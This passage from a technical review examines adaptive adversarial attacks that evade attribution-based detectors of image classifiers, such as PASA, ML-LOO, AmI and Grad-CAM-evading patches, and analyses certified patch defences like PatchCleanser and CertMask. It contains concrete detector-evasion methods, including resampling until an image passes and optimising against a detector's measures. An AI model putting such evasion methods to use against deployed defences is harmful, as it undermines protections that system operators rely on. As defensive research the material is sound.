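| 3-bit colour | 73% | 89% | 36% | 88% | 14% |
| Local smoothing | 97% | 99% | 17% | 99% | 3% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52% | 75% | 52% | 75% | 29% |

Without the extra aim, ADV² images were about as easy to detect as PGD images, and often easier. Adding it cut detection by local smoothing from 99% to 3% for images fitted to RTS. The maps' IoU changed little, from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS. An attacker can therefore pursue the first and third aims together with little loss, at least against these filters.

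The high detection rates for PGD seem to conflict with the 2024 comparison, in which feature squeezing had an AUC below 0.3 for PGD on ImageNet. But the experiments are hard to compare, because Zhang and colleagues used targeted attacks and the 2024 comparison used untargeted ones. A detection rate also means little without its false-alarm rate.

Noise-based detectors have the same weakness. Bhusal and colleagues note that other researchers got past the detector in *The Odds are Odd* with "mimicry" attacks, even though that detector examines more than 2,000 noisy copies of each image.

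### Adaptive attacks on PASA

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA, their noise-based detector, against three adaptive attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, using 1,000 images per attack. The first, modelled on ADV², adds a loss term that penalizes differences between the IG maps of the adversarial image and its clean original. The second penalizes differences between their class scores, an idea taken from a 2020 paper on adaptive attacks by Tramèr and others. The third combines the two.

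| What the attack matches | PASA's AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary PGD) | 0.98 | 0.065 seconds |
| Clean image's IG map | 0.75 | 26.21 seconds |
| Clean image's class scores | 0.76 | 0.32 seconds |
| Both | 0.69 | 28.33 seconds |

All three attacks fooled the classifier on every image. Their changes were barely larger than PGD's, with an average Euclidean length of 2.7 to 2.8 compared with 2.6.

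Bhusal and colleagues emphasise that the combined attack takes over 400 times as long as PGD, but the delay is weak protection. An attacker could make one image in 28 seconds and 1,000 in about eight hours. Matching the scores alone takes a third of a second and lowers the AUC almost as much as matching the map.

IG was harder to imitate than most of the methods that ADV² had attacked. The IoU between the adversarial and clean maps was only 43%, so PASA still had a difference to detect. Bhusal and colleagues do not give the IoU for ordinary PGD images, so we cannot tell how far the attack had moved the maps. They cite another study in which IG was also harder to imitate than layer-wise relevance propagation.

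The score-matching attack's goals conflict, because an image with exactly the clean image's scores would also get the clean image's correct label. Suppose the clean image scores 6 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The closest scores that give the label "dog" are about 3 for each, right at the decision boundary. An attacker would do better to copy the scores of a clean image of a dog.

Other detectors' results on the same images suggest that the attack pulled the images towards the boundary. Feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.13 for the ordinary PGD images and 0.54 for the adaptive ones. Filtering changed predictions on the ordinary PGD images much less than on clean images, but changed predictions on the adaptive images about as much as on clean ones. The AUC of TWS, a noise-based detector, rose from 0.14 to 0.35. That of MagNet, which relies on reconstruction errors, dropped from 0.91 to 0.51, although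 the attack was not designed to evade it.

PASA's AUC could fall below 0.69 under a different attack. All three attacks copied properties of the clean image, but none optimised the response to noise, which is what PASA measures. An adversarial image can match a clean one on a score and still respond differently to noise. Suppose the score is 5 for both images, but rises by 1 per unit of noise for the clean image and by 3 for the adversarial one. Noise of 0.1 then raises the clean image's score by 0.1 and the adversarial image's by 0.3.

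On CIFAR-10, noise usually changes the scores and attribution maps of adversarial images less than those of clean ones, so an attacker trying to evade PASA would want an image whose scores and map respond more to noise. Bhusal and colleagues point out that both of PASA's measurements are differentiable, so an attacker could include them directly in the objective. That would be a stronger test than the three they ran, so 0.69 is best read as the result against attackers who only partly adapted.

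### ML-LOO without an adaptive test

The 2019 preprint of ML-LOO contains no attack on the detector. All six attacks in its main experiments target only the classifier. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier detector, which trains a neural network on attribution maps, because an attacker can fool both that network and the classifier at once. The same criticism applies to their own logistic regression, because an attacker could also include it in the attack's objective.

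Such an attack would take a lot of computation. Each step on a 32 × 32 colour image would require running the network on 3,072 masked copies, so 40 steps would take about 123,000 runs, not counting the gradients. An attacker could reduce this by masking a random sample of the features at each step. It is unclear how well that would work, but the amount of computation alone would not make ML-LOO robust.

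The plain version, which uses only the spread of the output layer's LOO scores, is easier to evade. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is poor at detecting confident adversarial images, so an attacker could push the image further into the wrong class. PASA's combined attack also lowered the AUC of U-LOO, the simplified version based on IG, from 0.68 to 0.59. That attack was not aimed at U-LOO, so the result is only weak evidence about ML-LOO.

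### Patches that escape Grad-CAM

Jha and colleagues got their strongest results on adversarial patches, because attribution tends to concentrate on the patch. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) aimed to make patches that avoid this concentration. They targeted Grad-CAM, which is closely related to CAM but uses gradients to weight the feature maps.

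Their objective again combines a term that rewards the wrong label with one that penalises any part of the Grad-CAM heat map that falls on the patch. This is a variation on the first aim, because the map only has to leave out the patch and does not have to match the clean one.

Subramanya and colleagues tested 64 × 64 patches in the corner of 224 × 224 images, away from the main object. They used VGG19 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The second column of the table is the share of images whose label changed, and the last column is the share of the heat map that fell on the patch.

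| Patch | Label changed | Attacker's chosen label | Heat map on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, targeted | 99.98% | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| Evading Grad-CAM, targeted | 97.05% | 77.88% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary, untargeted | 99.94% | – | 50.9% |
| Evading Grad-CAM, untargeted | 99.95% | – | 2.6% |

The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so a uniform heat map would have 8.2% of its total there. The evading patches received a smaller share. Evasion lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from almost 100% to 78%, although most of the failures still produced some other wrong label. It did not lower the success rate of untargeted attacks.

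Subramanya and colleagues argue that a heat map that doesn't highlight the patch must be wrong, because the attacker changed only the patch. This is a cleaner test than altering the whole image, which might create real evidence in new places that a correct map would highlight. But Grad-CAM scores internal features, and a deep feature in one part of the image can depend on pixels far away. A patch could therefore cause the wrong label partly by changing the network's response to the rest of the scene.

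A person would still see the patch, since it covers a corner of the photograph. The attack hides the patch only from people or programs that rely on the heat map to find it. A defence that masked the area Grad-CAM highlights would cover the wrong part of the image, and the classifier might still output the attacker's label.

Jha and colleagues rank pixels with IG instead, and these patches were not optimised against it. Subramanya and colleagues report that the patches also do not show up in occlusion maps made by covering one 11 × 11 square at a time. Each square covers only 3% of the patch, so no position of the square will reveal the patch if its effect does not depend on any single small area. Jha and colleagues' ImageNet mask is not much larger, at 0.4% of a 224 × 224 image, or about 200 pixels. If all of those pixels fell on the patch, they would cover 5% of it.

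### The case of AmI

AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition, compares a network's label with the label from a modified copy of the network. Ma and Ye write that its developers claimed to detect at least 90% of CW attacks, but in 2019 Nicholas Carlini replied with adversarial images that AmI missed.

An image must receive the same wrong label from the original network and the modified copy to evade AmI. Evading Jha and colleagues' test is very similar, because an image must receive the same wrong label before and after masking. The successful evasion of AmI is therefore the nearest precedent for an attack on the masking test, although AmI modifies neurons and the masking test modifies pixels.

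Ma and Ye re-ran Carlini's attack in 2025 and reported better results for AmI. With AmI's default settings, they completed 4,264 of 6,705 attacks. Only 13 of the resulting images fooled the original classifier, and AmI flagged ten of them. After they changed one parameter from 60 to 5, it flagged all 13, which they describe as a 100% detection rate.

This does little to restore confidence in AmI. Three images are far too few to establish a detection rate. Ma and Ye also changed the detector after making the images, and an attacker who knew the new setting could have tailored new images to it. With that setting, AmI raised an alarm on 92% of the images that had not fooled the classifier, compared with about 0.2% at the default setting.

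The two runs are also hard to reconcile. The detector's settings cannot affect whether an image fools the original classifier, but 13 images fooled it in one run and 1,320 in the other. The 2,441 attacks missing from the first run could explain the difference.

Ma and Ye found that even the operating system and software library seemed to affect detection. AmI detected two of three adversarial images with PyTorch on Windows, two of four with PyTorch on a Mac, and none of four with Caffe on Linux. These samples are too small to measure the effect, but they are a reason to repeat any test on the system that will run the detector.

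### Testing a detector against an informed attacker

A detector's performance against standard attacks is a poor guide to its performance against an attacker who has studied it. The evaluator therefore has to design an attack for the particular detector and target every part of it. Bhusal and colleagues did this by attacking both the scores and the maps. They also note that evaluations commonly go wrong when the attack stops before it has converged or ignores a component of the defence.

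AmI's history also shows why an evaluator has to rerun an attack from the start whenever the defender changes a setting in response to it. The detector's false-alarm rate should stay fixed throughout, since a detector can catch every attack by flagging almost every input.

Sometimes changing the strength of a standard attack is enough to defeat a detector. The LID detector compares an image's internal features with those of its neighbours. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it had an AUC of 0.990 for CW. When they trained it on CW images of mixed confidence and tested it on low-confidence ones, its AUC was 0.445, which is worse than guessing. Evaluations should therefore cover a range of confidence levels before trying more elaborate attacks.

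### What this means for the flip fraction

None of these attacks directly targets the second aim, which is to keep the wrong label when the defender masks the pixels that IG ranks highest. The flip fraction may have remained reliable in Jha and colleagues' experiments partly because the attackers were not trying to change it.

The simplest way to evade the test is to make several adversarial images with an existing attack, check them against a copy of the detector, and submit only one that passes. On ImageNet, 29% of PGD images kept their label with the top 0.4% of pixels masked. If each of five images has an independent 29% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 82%. Patches would take more attempts, because only seven of the 376 successful toaster images (about one in 54) kept their label.

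Raising CW's confidence setting κ should also help the attacker by increasing the flip fraction, provided the masked pixels do not also contribute more. However, the perturbation would have to be larger and therefore more visible.

A fully adaptive attack would have to give the wrong label a large margin on both the original image and the masked one. This is complicated because whether a label changes is a yes-or-no outcome, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow, and because the choice of pixels to mask can change every time the image does. Attackers will probably be able to overcome both problems. They could use the margin on the masked image as a smooth substitute for the label, and Zhang and colleagues solved a problem similar to the second with MASK by alternately updating the image and its map.

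At the 0.4% masking level, clean photographs kept their label 67% of the time and adversarial images 29% of the time. An attack that raised the second figure to 67% would make the test no better than guessing at that level, so the attacker would not need every adversarial image to keep its label.

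## Limits on what such attacks can achieve

Even an attacker who knows the defence faces two mathematical constraints. Completeness requires the attribution maps for the old and new labels to change by a minimum amount, and a fully masked patch cannot influence the network. The first constraint applies to every successful attack but is of little use to a detector. Masks that cover the patch can guarantee detection only of attacks confined to a small region.

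### How far the maps have to move

Take a clean image x, its attacked version x*, one class c and a fixed baseline. As with PASA's noisy copies, completeness makes the totals of the two IG maps differ by exactly the change in the class's score:

Σᵢ [IGᵢ(x*) − IGᵢ(x)] = F_c(x*) − F_c(x)

By the triangle inequality, the sizes of a list of numbers add up to at least the size of their sum. The L1 distance between the maps, which adds up the absolute differences, therefore satisfies

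D_c = Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x*) − IGᵢ(x)| ≥ |F_c(x*) − F_c(x)|

Now suppose the attack changes the label from y to t. Applying the inequality to both classes gives

D_y + D_t ≥ [F_y(x) − F_y(x*)] + [F_t(x*) − F_t(x)]

and regrouping the right-hand side gives

D_y + D_t ≥ [F_y(x) − F_t(x)] + [F_t(x*) − F_y(x*)]

The first bracket is the lead of y over t in the clean image, which is at least the clean margin. The second is the lead of t over y in the attacked image, which is at least the adversarial margin. The two distances therefore add up to at least the sum of the margins.

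| | "Cat" | "Dog" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the clean image | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Score of the adversarial image | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Smallest possible distance between the maps | 2 | 4 | Total: 6 |

The attacker can choose how to divide the change of 6 between the classes. Lowering "cat" from 7 to 1 and leaving "dog" at 3 also gives "dog" a margin of 2. The "cat" map then has to move by at least 6, but the "dog" map doesn't have to move, so a defender who compares only the "dog" maps could miss the attack.

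### Training a network to keep its maps steady

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020). They average the two distances and prove that the average is at least half the clean lead of y over t. Their proof also contains the adversarial margin, but they drop it from the final bound. In the example above, their bound is 2, while keeping the margin would give 3.

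The shorter bound was still fairly tight on small networks. On MNIST, the median bound was 8.11 and the median distance was 9.82. On CIFAR-10, the median bound was 3.54 and the median distance was 4.36.

They also wrote an attack that changes the label while keeping the maps as close to the clean ones as possible. They used CAM, which also satisfies completeness and takes much less computation than IG. On CIFAR-10, raising the perturbation limit by 60% changed the distance from the clean maps by about 9% when the attack had to control only the true class's map, but by about 3% when it had to control both maps. This helps explain the success of ADV², because Boopathy and colleagues say that success was measured on a single class.

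During training, the defender has the clean image and can make the attacked one, so they can penalise the distance directly. Boopathy and colleagues add 0.01 times the distance to the ordinary training loss. Because the defender doesn't know which wrong label an attacker will choose, the researchers include the maps of all the wrong classes and weight each by the probability the network gives that class on the perturbed image. Their Int version uses the perturbation that moves the maps furthest, while Int2 uses the one that raises the classification loss most.

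The table shows accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacked columns use 200 steps of PGD. Training used perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 76.5% | 6% |
| Adversarial | 89% | 0% | 72% | 17% |
| Int, true class's map only | 12.5% | 8% | 68.5% | 6.5% |
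| Int | 79% | 14% | 73.5% | 27% |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 69% | 29% |

Penalising only the true class's map barely helped, which supports the argument for using both classes. Ordinary adversarial training did better on MNIST at the attack strength used in training, but failed completely at ε = 0.4. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test images. If so, the standard errors on attacked CIFAR-10 images are about 3 points, and the gap between Int and Int2 there could be due to chance. The lead of both methods over adversarial training is probably real, although all the accuracies are low.

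### What the bound does not give a detector

A deployed detector has x* but not x, so it cannot compute either distance. It can compute the IG maps of x*, but by completeness each map sums to the class score for x* minus the score for the baseline. The network provides both scores without attribution.

Each map normally explains the predicted class, so a person who could see both images would usually see maps for different classes. In the example, these are the "cat" map of the clean image and the "dog" map of the adversarial one. Both predicted classes score 7. If the black baseline scores 0 for both, each map sums to 7, and the lower bound on the distance between the maps is zero. The maps may still differ a great deal, but completeness does not guarantee it. In the adaptive attack on PASA, IG was hard to imitate, and the maps overlapped by only 43%.

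A large L1 distance can also be hard to see. An attacker who could spread a total change of 4 evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image would alter each attribution by less than 0.00003.

The bound also does not determine how masking affects an image. Suppose two adversarial images have the same class scores and a margin of 2, so completeness gives the same bound for both. In the first, a single pixel contributes 5 to the margin, and in the second, 1,000 pixels contribute 0.005 each. If the score is linear, masking the top-ranked pixel changes the first image's label, while masking the top ten pixels lowers the second image's margin by only 0.05.

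Pushing an image further into the wrong class increases the adversarial margin, which raises the bound. A larger margin also tends to make the wrong label survive masking, so an attacker may have to disturb the maps more to pass the masking test.

### A mask that covers the whole patch

Adversarial patches face a stricter limit because the attacker can put anything inside one region of the image but cannot change the rest. Covering that region removes the attack completely. The *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) slides a mask across the image and looks for masked copies that get a different label. On MNIST, it uses a 7 × 7 mask against a 5 × 5 patch, so nine mask positions usually cover the patch entirely.

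The defender has to know the largest patch the attacker might use, and needs a set of masks such that any patch of that size fits inside at least one of them. The detector flags an image if any mask changes its label. If the network classifies the clean image x correctly under every single mask, no patch can change the label without setting off the alarm:

1. Let y be the correct label, and let the patch change the label of the attacked image x* to t.
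2. Some mask m covers the patch. The images x and x* are identical outside the patch, and m puts the same fill over everything inside, so G(x*, m) = G(x, m).
3. The network labels G(x, m) as y, so it also labels G(x*, m) as y.
4. The label of x* is t without the mask and y with it, so the detector flags x*.

The proof holds whatever the patch contains and whatever the attacker knows. It shows that, for clean images that meet the condition, the adversarial versions are less stable under masking. In the 2019 experiments, masking changed the label of almost every image on which three particular patches had fooled the classifier, but a new patch could have behaved differently.

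The masks do not have to start at every pixel. On a line of pixels, masks placed s pixels apart must be at least p + s − 1 pixels long to cover every patch of length p. For example, three-pixel masks that start at positions 0, 2 and 3 cover every two-pixel patch on a line of six pixels.

### Recovering the correct label

Detection alone does not produce a usable answer, and an attacker can exploit this by setting off the alarm every time. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, add a second round of masking to recover the correct label:

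1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If the minority label survives all of them, return it.
3. If no minority label survives, return the majority label.

In their illustration, a patched photograph of a dog gives mostly "cat" in the first round of masking, with one "dog" and one "fox". The mask that gave "dog" covers the patch, so adding a second mask doesn't change the label. The mask that gave "fox" leaves the patch visible, so the label changes when a second mask covers the patch. The defence therefore discards "fox" and returns "dog".

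The procedure always works if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. Step 1 cannot return a wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the correct label. Step 2 cannot return a wrong minority label, because one of the second masks covers the patch. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority and step 2 returns it, so the procedure never reaches step 3.

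Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that satisfy the two-mask condition. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the image. Without the defence, the same vision transformer classifies 84.8% of clean images correctly. An attacker using such a patch cannot cause an error on the certified 62.1% of images but might on the others, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

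Certified accuracy depends on the size, number and shape of the patches. It drops to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. In a test on 500 images, it was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. Allowing any rectangle that covers up to 1% of the image, rather than only squares, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

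### Model runs and false alarms

PatchCleanser uses 36 masks by default. Against a 32 × 32 patch, which covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, its formula gives masks of 64 × 64 pixels. Each mask hides 8% of the image, twenty times as much as Jha and colleagues' ImageNet mask.

Classifying an image takes 36 runs of the network if every masked copy gets the same label, and each mask that produces a minority label can add another 35. Certifying an image takes up to 666 runs, one for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, classification took an average of 672 milliseconds per image. A smaller set of masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%, because a smaller set needs larger masks. With four masks, each would have to hide a third of the image.

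The one-round detector needs less computation, but it raises a false alarm on any clean image whose label changes under one of the masks, which may happen because the mask hides the object. With the same masks, Xiang and colleagues certified at most 74.3% of ImageNet images for detection by the Minority Reports method. If that figure came from flagging every disagreement, the detector would raise a false alarm on at least 10.5% of clean images, since the network alone gets 84.8% right. If 100 of every 10,000 images were attacks, there would be about 1,040 false alarms, and only 9% of all alarms would be real even if the detector caught every attack.

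PatchCleanser avoids most of this drawback by always returning a label. A disagreement on a clean image requires extra computation but usually still leads to the correct label, so clean accuracy drops by less than one point.

The guarantee also depends on a network that classifies images accurately when regions are missing. By default, Xiang and colleagues train theirs on images with two randomly placed 128 × 128 squares removed. This may not be enough if a small part of the image determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) gives the example of speed-limit signs, whose digits a single mask can hide. On traffic signs, the original PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of only 1.7% to 4.8%. Training the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, mostly near the centre, raised this to between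 53.5% and 60.0%.

### Results since PatchCleanser

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps the two-round procedure and changes how the classifier is trained. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's internal feature maps instead of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified masking to images with several labels, but still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for images with one label.

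*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy, 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, with one round of masking. The table compares this with other results on vision transformers for the same patch size.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | Xiang and colleagues |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4% | 64.9% | Lyu and colleagues |
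| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert* |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | Lyu and colleagues |

The CertMask result needs caution because the published proofs cover the placement of the masks but not the voting rule, which can fail. The masks cover every possible patch position k times. If the predictions on the masked copies differ, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is no such label.

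Suppose k = 6 and the clean image shows a dog. Six masks cover the patch, and the classifier labels those copies "dog". The patch makes it label most of the other copies "cat". If one more mask hides enough of the patch for its copy to be labelled "dog" too, "dog" appears seven times. No label then appears exactly six times, so the rule returns "cat". The reported 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for detection alone, so it may reflect a guarantee that the masked copies disagree, not that the defence recovers the right label.

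CertMask may not save computation either, although Lyu and colleagues emphasise that the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. By their formula, sixfold coverage of a 32-pixel patch with 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies, more than the 666 runs needed to certify an image with PatchCleanser's default set.

MRCert has a lower certified accuracy because it addresses a harder problem, which is certifying images that may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test images with known labels. For an image that may contain a patch, one could replace the unknown correct label with the predicted one and run the two-mask check. Zhou and colleagues prove that this check never gives a certificate if a patch has changed the predicted label of a certifiable image, because the mask that covers the patch restores the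 correct label, which disagrees with the prediction.

MRCert tests up to four masks at once. It issues a certificate if it would return the same label for every image that differs from the input by one patch. The clean original is one of those images, so it must get the same label.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by attacking 500 ImageNet images with real patches. Among the images that fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE certified none of them. Checking the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

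### Why the masks ignore attributions

Covering the top-ranked region of an attribution map would take far fewer runs than trying every mask. But the map depends on the attacked image, so the attacker can influence where the mask goes, as with the patches that escape Grad-CAM. If the mask misses the patch, G(x*, m) and G(x, m) are no longer equal and the proof fails. The attacker has no control over masks that the defender fixes in advance.

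Jha and colleagues' ImageNet mask would also be too small, because even with perfect placement it would cover only a fifth of a 2% patch.

Attributions can still save time without weakening the guarantee if the defender uses them only to decide which masks to try first. The one-round detector can stop as soon as a mask changes the label, so a good attribution map would lead to earlier alarms on patched images. With a misleading map, the detector would take longer but would still try every mask.

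None of this protects against FGSM, PGD or other attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. A 64 × 64 mask leaves 92% of such a perturbation in place, so no masked copy of the attacked image matches the clean image under the same mask. An attacker could optimise the perturbation so that all 36 copies get the same wrong label, and PatchCleanser would then return that label in its first step. The same can happen with a patch larger than the defender allowed for, because no single mask covers all of it.
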